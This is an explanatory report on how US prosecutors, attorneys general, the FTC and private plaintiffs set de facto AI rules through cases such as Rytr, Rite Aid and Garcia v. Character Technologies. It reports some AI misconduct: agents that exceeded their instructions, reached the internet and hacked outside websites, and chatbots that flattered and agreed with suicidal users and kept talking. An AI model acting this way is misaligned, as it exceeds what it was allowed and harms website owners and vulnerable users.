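# How local and state enforcement sets AI rules in the United States before Congress does

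## Who can enforce what, and how a single case becomes a rule

In the United States, most of the legal pressure on companies that build artificial intelligence comes from laws that legislators and judges made for other purposes. Prosecutors, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and private plaintiffs apply existing law on fraud, dangerous products and crime to chatbots and the models that run them. Setting standards for an industry through individual cases instead of statutes or published rules is called regulation by enforcement. Sometimes a standard spreads well beyond the original defendant. It is a de facto rule if companies follow it because of enforcement or the threat of it, even though no legislature or agency has adopted it.

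As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI statute. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general was still asking for one in September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), and Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) treated a federal standard as something the midterm elections might still bring. Washington had tried to replace state rules through bills in Congress and the executive order of December 2025, but these efforts had not led to a comprehensive statute.

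### The four kinds of enforcer

A district attorney is the elected chief prosecutor of a county or district. Most of the work is criminal, but some states also let district attorneys and the lawyers who represent large cities bring civil consumer cases. California does so through its Unfair Competition Law, a 1933 statute against any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business act. Because the statute covers "unlawful" acts, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. A court can then order the company to stop and to give money back. Public prosecutors can also collect civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If violations are counted per user of a popular app, a million of them would put the maximum penalty at $2.5 billion. Judges set the actual figure, and they may consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant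 owns.

Until 2020 it was unclear whether a county prosecutor in California could seek civil remedies for violations outside the county. The district attorney of Orange County had sued several drug companies for delaying a generic version of a cholesterol drug. The companies asked the trial court to strike sixteen references to "California" from his complaint, arguing that his authority ended at the county line. Justice Liu (2020), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court*, held that a district attorney may seek civil penalties and restitution for violations anywhere in the state, although the office's criminal powers still stop at the county border. The state attorney general can take over such a case, and a district attorney cannot bargain away the attorney general's own power to sue.

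California's attorney general, supporting the companies, had warned that local prosecutors would compete to settle first and keep the penalties for local use. Liu agreed that the concern had merit, but answered that legislators could reasonably prefer overlapping enforcers to the risk that nobody would bring the case, and that no one had pointed to widespread problems. The dispute over AI involves the same disagreement, with states in place of counties.

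A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, usually elected, who can sue companies on behalf of the state and its people. The office's main tool against technology companies is the state's consumer protection statute, a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has one. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026), a memo from a law firm that defends companies, attorneys general have investigative powers similar to those of federal agencies and wide discretion over what to pursue. A lawyer writing as theinnovationattorney adds in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that they don't have to prove that any specific consumer was harmed, only that the practice was unfair or deceptive. The details vary by state. New York's general consumer law, for example, covered only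 deceptive conduct until a 2026 change let the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive conduct too.

Attorneys general often work together in multistate actions, where one office leads and the others share the evidence from a single subpoena. Elections are their weak point, because a company under investigation may decide to wait for the next attorney general. After the 2025 elections, Republicans held 27 of the offices and Democrats 24, counting the District of Columbia, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *2025 State AG Year in Review*, and more than thirty were due on the ballot in 2026.

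The FTC can act nationwide under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC (2025) explains both terms in a memo on its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The agency investigates consumer matters through civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas but can also require written answers to questions.

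The FTC has less power than California to take money from companies. A company that settles an administrative case accepts an order about its conduct without admitting liability. The FTC can seek civil penalties if the company later violates that order, or if a company violates a trade regulation rule or one of the narrower statutes that carry penalties. To recover money for consumers after an administrative case, the FTC must show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency can write rules for a whole industry only where it has reason to believe that a practice is prevalent, and the procedure includes hearings with limited cross-examination. It has no criminal powers under the FTC Act, and private litigants cannot enforce the Act, according to the legal text *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*.

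Private plaintiffs can sue over their own injuries, alone or as a class, without an official's permission. They can win damages, which public penalties do not replace. They also face limits that prosecutors do not. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties, and since a 2004 ballot measure they must have lost money or property to sue. Public and private suits now tend to be filed around the same time. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

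### The general laws they use

Consumer protection statutes cover the widest range of claims. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Arizona's October complaint accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety, concealing design features that foster dependence, and selling an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks. It also accuses the company of providing inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice and failing to secure the closed environments in which it tests its models. Together, these claims come close to a full regulatory agenda, and Arizona brought them all under one statute that does not mention AI.

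A deception claim requires a misleading statement or omission. Attorneys general can therefore hold a company to more if it publishes detailed safety commitments than if it promises little. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which is a problem if the aim is openness about risk. An unfairness claim does not depend on what the company said, but the enforcer must prove that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, at least where state law follows the federal test.

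Arkansas added three claims that come more from court decisions than from statutes. Under product liability, a seller is responsible for a defective design or a missing warning, often without proof of carelessness. For negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, carelessly breached it and so caused the harm. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and a court can order the defendant to end it. All three fit software imperfectly. Defendants can argue that a chatbot's words are not a product, or that the user's own decision broke the chain of causation, and judges disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond traditional cases such as blocked roads and polluted water.

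Charity law lets attorneys general supervise property that founders or donors have dedicated to a charitable purpose. This gave Delaware and California a say when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, reorganized. States can also use their licensing laws. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania action against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, over bots that allegedly presented themselves as licensed psychiatrists.

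Criminal complicity is the most severe legal theory and the least tested. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a crime is a principal and can be convicted of the crime itself. American criminal law has no direct precedent for applying this to a software product, according to theinnovationattorney. Prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, and complicity ordinarily depends on intent, which is hard to show when a company's model answered a stranger's questions.

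### Legal force, from letter to precedent

The actions that enforcers and courts take vary widely in legal weight, and news coverage tends to understate the differences. The table lists these actions from weakest to strongest.

| Act | Legal effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Public letter | States concerns or demands | Nobody |
| Subpoena or civil investigative demand | Requires documents, testimony or answers | The recipient, subject to objections in court |
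| Complaint | Opens a lawsuit with allegations | Nobody yet, though the defendant must respond |
| Ruling that a claim may proceed | Lets the suit continue, usually into discovery | The parties |
| Settlement or consent order | Fixes payments and terms of conduct | Those who sign |
| Verdict, once the court enters judgment | Decides disputed facts and often money | The parties |
| Published appellate decision | Decides a question of law | The parties, and lower courts in that jurisdiction in every later case |

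Even a letter has some legal use. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies about chatbots that could expose children to sexualized content, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The companies had no duty to reply, but they will struggle to claim later that they did not know about the risk. That matters in California, where willfulness and persistence help determine the size of a penalty.

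A subpoena has force because a court can enforce it. If a company refuses an FTC demand, the agency must ask a federal judge to order compliance, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys that order.

A judge who allows a claim to proceed has decided only that the plaintiff's factual allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. The ruling matters in practice mainly because it lets the case move to discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Other judges may adopt the reasoning but do not have to.

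A consent order is a settlement with binding terms of conduct, and even a very large one binds only the parties that sign it. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled claims by attorneys general that it had built its apps to encourage compulsive use by teenagers. The judge signed the consent judgment the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continued, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In March a New Mexico jury had assessed a $375 million penalty against Meta, Claims Journal (2026) reported, but that verdict also places no obligation on other companies. Another jury could hear much the same evidence about a competitor and find in its favor.

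Only a published appellate decision is precedent in the strict sense. *Abbott Laboratories* is such a decision. It arose from a dispute over sixteen references in one complaint, and every trial court in California must now apply its holding to every later Unfair Competition Law case brought by a district attorney, whoever the defendant is. Judges in other states may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

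Federal consumer law has an exception to the rule that orders bind only their parties. If the FTC wins a fully litigated administrative case and issues a final cease-and-desist order, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the same practice knowing it is unlawful. The agency typically proves that knowledge by showing that it sent the company a copy or synopsis of the decision. A consent order, which settles a case, does not allow the FTC to seek these penalties from other companies.

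### How weaker acts change conduct nationwide

Most AI enforcement so far falls in the upper rows of that table, but it still influences companies. Taylor and colleagues, who defend businesses against attorneys general, report that these officials have publicly called enforcement actions and substantial settlements the most effective way to regulate AI in its early days.

A single case can become a national rule partly because a company generally offers the same model to the whole country, so a court order about how it trains or tests that model has effects beyond the state that wins it. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want, among other things, injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until specific safeguards are in place, and OpenAI could not pause its testing for Kansas alone. But a company can turn on age checks, time limits and warning screens by location if it thinks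 the savings are worth the trouble. The pressure toward a single national standard is therefore strongest for changes to how a model is trained or tested.

Settlements also serve as templates, and the lawyers who drafted the Meta agreement included provisions to spread its restrictions across companies and states. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, with $12 billion guaranteed. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that roughly $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent restrictions for teenagers and comparable payments. These rivals can meet the conduct condition by signing a similar settlement, becoming subject to a law with equivalent duties, or complying voluntarily and having their compliance verified. If Meta accepts stricter terms from any one state, all the others get them within 30 days.

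This gives the defendant a reason to campaign for the rule. The phrase "new industry standard" comes from Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), in which the company urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures and argued that teenagers who meet limits on one app move to another. In *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* (Bell, 2026), legal experts said the competitors might have to reshape their apps, though none had signed anything at that point.

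If later settlements use the Meta text as a template, they will repeat its weaknesses. New Mexico stayed outside the deal, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the national terms did not go as far as what his state had already secured alone (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The national terms were what one defendant was willing to accept in the second week of a trial.

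Complaints spread faster than settlements because copying a complaint requires no one's agreement. The eight October suits share counsel and long identical passages, and they reuse the theory that attorneys general had just pressed against Meta. Together with Florida's earlier suit, they put many of the same claims before nine state courts. The judges may well reach different rulings, but a company has to plan for the least favorable one.

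Lawsuits can also make internal company documents public. The October complaints draw for now on chat logs and whistleblower accounts, Zweifel-Keegan observes. Discovery could add internal test results and staff messages, and every other plaintiff can use whatever enters the public court record. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited Meta's settlement partly to the evidence emerging at trial. Settling early also keeps further evidence from coming out. Meta's trial ended in under ten days, and the states will apparently have to keep its independent auditor's reports confidential.

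A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about material legal proceedings, including some government investigations, so a subpoena that binds nobody else can appear in a prospectus. Bloomberg Intelligence put the theoretical exposure of the social media companies at almost $400 billion, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). It is doubtful that such figures change behavior much. Meta's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 dealt almost entirely with spending on AI, even though trials were pending. Insurers can put more direct pressure on companies by raising premiums, excluding AI claims or insisting on safeguards before they write a policy.

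The last step is for legislators to turn the terms from a de facto rule into law. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argues that Florida's complaint against OpenAI gives other plaintiffs a model for their own suits and shows lawmakers which chatbot features they might ban, whether or not Florida wins. Legislatures also influence lawsuits, since the October complaints largely track what state legislatures had debated over the previous year. The Meta agreement gives the states a financial stake in legislation. A statute that imposes equivalent duties on TikTok, YouTube and Snap would satisfy the conduct condition, and if the three also took on comparable payments, Meta would owe the states the rest.

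## The Federal Trade Commission's AI orders, and their reversal

The FTC built its approach to technology companies on settlements long before it brought cases about AI. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, a 2014 law review article, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that those settlements had come to work much like case law. The agency had brought privacy cases since the late 1990s, but nearly every company settled, so courts had written almost no opinions on them. Companies' privacy lawyers studied the FTC's complaints and consent orders the way other lawyers study judgments.

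Settlement suits both sides. The company often pays little or nothing for a first violation and avoids years of litigation, and the agency gets an order that typically lasts twenty years. The agency publishes the complaint and proposed order for comment, so other lawyers can compare the alleged facts with their own clients' practices. Commissioners mostly stuck to earlier positions, which made the next case fairly predictable. Solove and Hartzog also found that the FTC began by holding companies to the promises in their own privacy policies and went on to apply minimum standards, above all for data security, whatever a company had promised.

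FTC settlements least resemble case law in how they test legal theories. A judge hears two sides and gives reasons for a decision, but in a settlement the FTC writes the complaint, and the company, the only party with an interest in contesting it, has agreed not to. The company may also accept terms that no court would have imposed. A lawyer who reads the order later can't easily tell which terms reflect a legal duty and which the company accepted to end the case.

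### Fair notice: Wyndham and LabMD

The Constitution requires the government to give fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing anyone. Section 5 does not mention passwords or firewalls, and the FTC had no data security rule for most businesses. Companies argued that it was unfair to expect them to infer one from other companies' settlements.

The hotel company Wyndham made this argument after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers took payment card data on more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead. Because Wyndham had insisted that judges, not the agency, should interpret the statute,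 the court asked only whether the company could have foreseen that a judge might find its conduct unfair under the statute's cost-benefit test. The court thought that possibility should have been obvious to Wyndham after the second break-in, at the latest.

The FTC won, but the decision only partly supports treating settlements as case law. In a footnote, the judges agreed with Wyndham that earlier consent orders were little help in working out what the law required, because companies admit no liability in them and the orders mostly govern future conduct. The judges gave more weight to the complaints the FTC had published alongside those orders and to its 2007 guidebook on data security. On this view, other companies can learn more about the law from the allegations in a settled case than from the settlement's terms.

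LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, refused to settle. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer and exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC's administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015 because the agency had not shown likely harm. The commissioners overruled him the next year and ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect patients' data. In 2018 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the order.

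The judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's lax security was an unfair practice. They objected that the order did not tell the company to stop any specific act. Instead, it required LabMD to overhaul its security to meet an undefined standard of reasonableness. If the FTC later accused LabMD of contempt, a trial judge would have to hear experts from both sides and decide what the order had meant, and could end up managing the company's security.

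The FTC responded by writing more specific orders, which required safeguards such as encryption and a yearly certification by a senior officer. An AI order that required "reasonable" safety testing would invite a challenge like LabMD's, at least in the southeastern states where that decision is binding. Naming particular tests would avoid the problem, but tests for frontier models go out of date within months, and the order might last two decades.

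### Deleted models and a ban on facial recognition

The FTC's best-known early AI case was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, for about a year it gave that choice only to people in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, and switched the feature on for everyone else. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses.

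The 2021 order imposed no fine, but it required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had left, the facial data it had extracted without consent, and any model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos. The last requirement went well beyond the photos Everalbum had wrongly kept. It covered models trained even partly on users' facial data, which would otherwise have let the company keep most of the photos' value after deleting them. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called this a course correction because the FTC had let earlier violators keep technology built on data they should not have had. In 2022 the FTC obtained the same remedy from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which also paid $1.5 million over an app that had collected children's data without parental consent.

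Developers have no reliable way to remove particular data from a trained frontier model without retraining it. An order like Everalbum's would therefore mean deleting the whole model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The threat of such an order gives the agency leverage in negotiations. It is doubtful that a judge would impose one over a developer's objection, and neither Everalbum nor WW tested this, because both companies agreed to their terms.

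The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, concerned how an AI system was used rather than how it was trained. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more of them in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl. The agency also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its errors afterwards.

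Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. It also had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had built from them. Before using any other automated biometric system, it had to test for errors and bias, and it had to shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, told industry to treat these terms as a baseline for any program meant to keep algorithms fair. Rite Aid, already in bankruptcy when it settled, closed its last stores in 2025, well before the ban would have expired.

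The DoNotPay case raised a simpler issue, whether a company had evidence for its advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. A January 2025 order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming to match a professional without evidence. The FTC could have brought the same kind of case over a product that didn't use AI, and commissioners of both parties supported this one.

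### Rytr: an order unmade by order

The DoNotPay case was part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies in September 2024. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff described three of the five as familiar kinds of fraud. The case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, was the most ambitious of the five.

Rytr's features included a tool for writing testimonials and reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In Rare Move, FTC Sets Aside Rytr Order for Burdening AI Innovation*, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's only likely use was to produce fake ones. The agency argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive and that offering such a tool was unfair in itself. It did not accuse Rytr of lying to anyone. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the Commission approved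 an order banning it from selling any service for generating reviews. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

The dissenters' view prevailed about a year later. President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025 and removed the two remaining Democratic commissioners in March. In July the White House's AI Action Plan directed the agency to review its past orders and try to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies this as the first action under that review.

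The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations: it supplies deceptive marketing material, it sells something inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commission concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr had written no deceptive marketing, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. The FTC's original complaint also didn't allege that anyone had published a single fake review or that Rytr knew of one. The commission rejected the unfairness claim as well, because the agency had neither alleged likely injury nor cited any evidence that harm outweighed the tool's benefits. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and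 smartphones.

The pencil comparison is only partly convincing because Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, kept records showing that one customer had produced thousands of product reviews. But the commissioners had a point that the agency had not linked those records to any actual deception, which it could have investigated before it settled.

The order was easy to undo. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission reopen an order when it believes the public interest requires this. It must normally give the company notice and thirty days to answer, but Rytr consented and waived those rights, so Ferguson and Meador could act without a hearing or a judge. No one had contested the settlement in court when the Commission made it, or defended it when the Commission set it aside. The order had lasted a year and six days, so a competitor that had withdrawn its own review-writing tool because of the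 Rytr case would have followed a rule that was soon dropped.

Ferguson and Meador still cited DoNotPay with approval and promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service that supposedly ran on AI. Ferguson and Meador rejected the theory that a toolmaker is answerable for misuse it had no reason to know about. Many state consumer protection statutes direct judges to consider the FTC's reading of Section 5, so AI companies sued by attorneys general can now quote the Rytr reasoning in their defense.

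### Questions to chatbot makers

The agency can also influence companies without accusing them of anything. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports on their business for a general study. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, all of which offered chatbots that can act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, design and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits.

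Studies of this kind are slow, and the FTC took almost four years to publish findings from a similar one on social media and video services that began in 2020. Some companies changed their products much sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls before the end of September, and in October Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended conversations for users under 18, citing regulators' questions among its reasons. The inquiry probably contributed, but both companies also faced lawsuits from bereaved parents and pressure from state officials, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the FTC.

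### A federal objection to state AI laws

The executive order of December 2025 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency missed that deadline by more than three months, releasing a proposal on 1 July 2026. The Federal Register printed it six days later as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with comments due by the end of the month. The FTC announced that both commissioners had voted for it.

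In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that if people reasonably expect a chatbot to pursue accuracy and the goals they set, a company deceives them by secretly steering its answers toward some other goal, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The agency concludes that federal law impliedly preempts, or displaces, such a state law to the extent that the two conflict. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, although Colorado had by then replaced the version that the executive order criticized.

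Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that under the proposal, the agency would not treat honest errors as violations in themselves, though a company that exaggerates how rarely its system errs could still be liable. Blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks would not be violations either. A developer that steers its model to put other goals ahead of the user's can avoid deceiving anyone by making that clear.

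This last concession weakens the case for preemption. A company can obey both governments by following Colorado's law and telling its users that it does. The FTC would then have to show that the state law obstructs the purposes of the FTC Act, which is harder to argue because the Act has coexisted with state consumer laws for decades.

The document's legal form is another weakness. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding kind of agency guidance and calls the request for public comments a curious step. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal drug regulator's bare assertion that its rules overrode state lawsuits. In its comment, the privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws and had not shown how complying with a state law deceives anyone. The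 digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed in its own comment that the FTC lacks authority, and added that the agency would violate the First Amendment by becoming an arbiter of which AI answers are accurate enough. The First Amendment objection is strongest where accuracy is in dispute. The FTC may punish a false advertisement, but to enforce this policy on a contested political question, it would have to decide what an undistorted answer looks like.

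Even if no court adopts the theory, a developer could cite it when resisting a state attorney general, or could respond by adding a disclosure to its terms of service. EFF also warned that vague wording in a statement written at the president's direction would make it easier for officials to pressure developers informally.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 the FTC turned to frontier developers. An agency spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In the preceding months, the companies had disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside websites. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News'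 *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

On 14 October, the day eight states sued OpenAI, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

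Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. At that point the agency had demanded evidence but had not sued either company.

A lawsuit would apply Section 5 to a new kind of case. Some of the incidents involved unreleased models, and the people most directly harmed were owners of hacked websites, who may never have bought anything from the developer. To call the conduct unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, an element that Ferguson and Meador found missing in the Rytr complaint. The request for marketing materials suggests an easier claim: that the companies misled customers about how safe their products were or how well their safeguards worked. The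 agency could rely on DoNotPay for that claim and would not need to revive the theory it abandoned in Rytr.

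## Private lawsuits over chatbot deaths and training data

When a company settles with the FTC, a judge seldom writes an opinion on the agency's legal theory. Private suits have produced more opinions, most of them on early motions. Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths and psychological injuries, and authors, music publishers and other copyright owners have sued developers for copying their work to train models.

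### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that are often modeled on celebrities or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and his mental health declined severely not long afterwards, according to his mother's complaint as summarized in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court. Google had employed both men before they started the company and had since hired them back.

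The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that product liability law covers physical goods, not words. Judges have long taken that view of books. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and sued its publisher, claiming the book was a defective product. The fault was in the book's information, which the court did not regard as a product.

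On 21 May 2025 Conway held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app's design, but not for those that arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia had complained, for example, that the company did not confirm users' ages and that its characters passed themselves off as real people. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

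That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters a distressed user and agrees with whatever he says, because the developer produces that tendency in training but the user experiences it only as words. Conway did not have to sort the claims that finely because she was deciding only whether the case could continue.

The defendants also relied on the First Amendment, which has defeated similar suits over films, songs and video games. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. She thought the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Futurism reported. But she also ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to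 receive the chatbots' "speech". Her ruling postponed the constitutional question, and the company could have raised it again on a fuller record.

The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called Conway's analysis cursory, and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argued that her ruling was wrong. The criticism has some merit, because it is odd to doubt that the output is speech if users have a constitutional right to receive it. But a ruling for the company on that issue might not have ended the case, because a claim about age checks does not depend on what any chatbot wrote.

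Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let Garcia proceed against the founders, and against Google for its alleged part in developing the technology.

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, so the next step was exchanging evidence. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. Google settled too, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, but lawyers still cite her order often because they have little else to cite.

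### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that he had asked ChatGPT about ways to take his own life, and that his parents allege it gave him information, including about the method he used. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

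The parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI already had technology that stopped conversations when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it when users talked about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). This comparison could matter a great deal to a jury, because California jurors deciding whether a design is defective can consider whether a safer one was feasible. The parents also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm.

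OpenAI answered in November that it had not caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use, partly by getting around its safeguards. The two sides' numbers are compatible. Together they indicate that ChatGPT repeatedly detected danger and recommended help but kept the conversation going. The legal dispute is over whether ChatGPT's response was good enough and whether it caused his death.

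That same month, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Garcia, filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users (Fortune (2025)).

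The lawyers asked the California courts to put these cases and Raine before a single judge. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants, the same product and terabytes of the same data, and that separate judges might contradict each other in a field with hardly any appellate decisions. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, and included four newer suits, for a total of twelve. The group is officially Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Each family keeps its own claim, but one judge manages the evidence and decides the shared legal questions.

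OpenAI supported coordination and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over. This delayed the Raines, who had sued months before most of the others. Murphy also designated one appellate district to review the proceeding. A published opinion from that court on chatbot liability would set the kind of precedent that Garcia did not.

The proceeding has added cases faster than it has progressed. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs it, appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By 1 December it included 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

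The main legal question, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, was still open at that point. OpenAI's filings describe it as a "software based service" (National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026)), and strict product liability does not apply to services. If Schulman agrees, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. He could also take a middle course by adopting Conway's distinction between an app's design and its content, though he does not have to. OpenAI will probably also raise the First Amendment and Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

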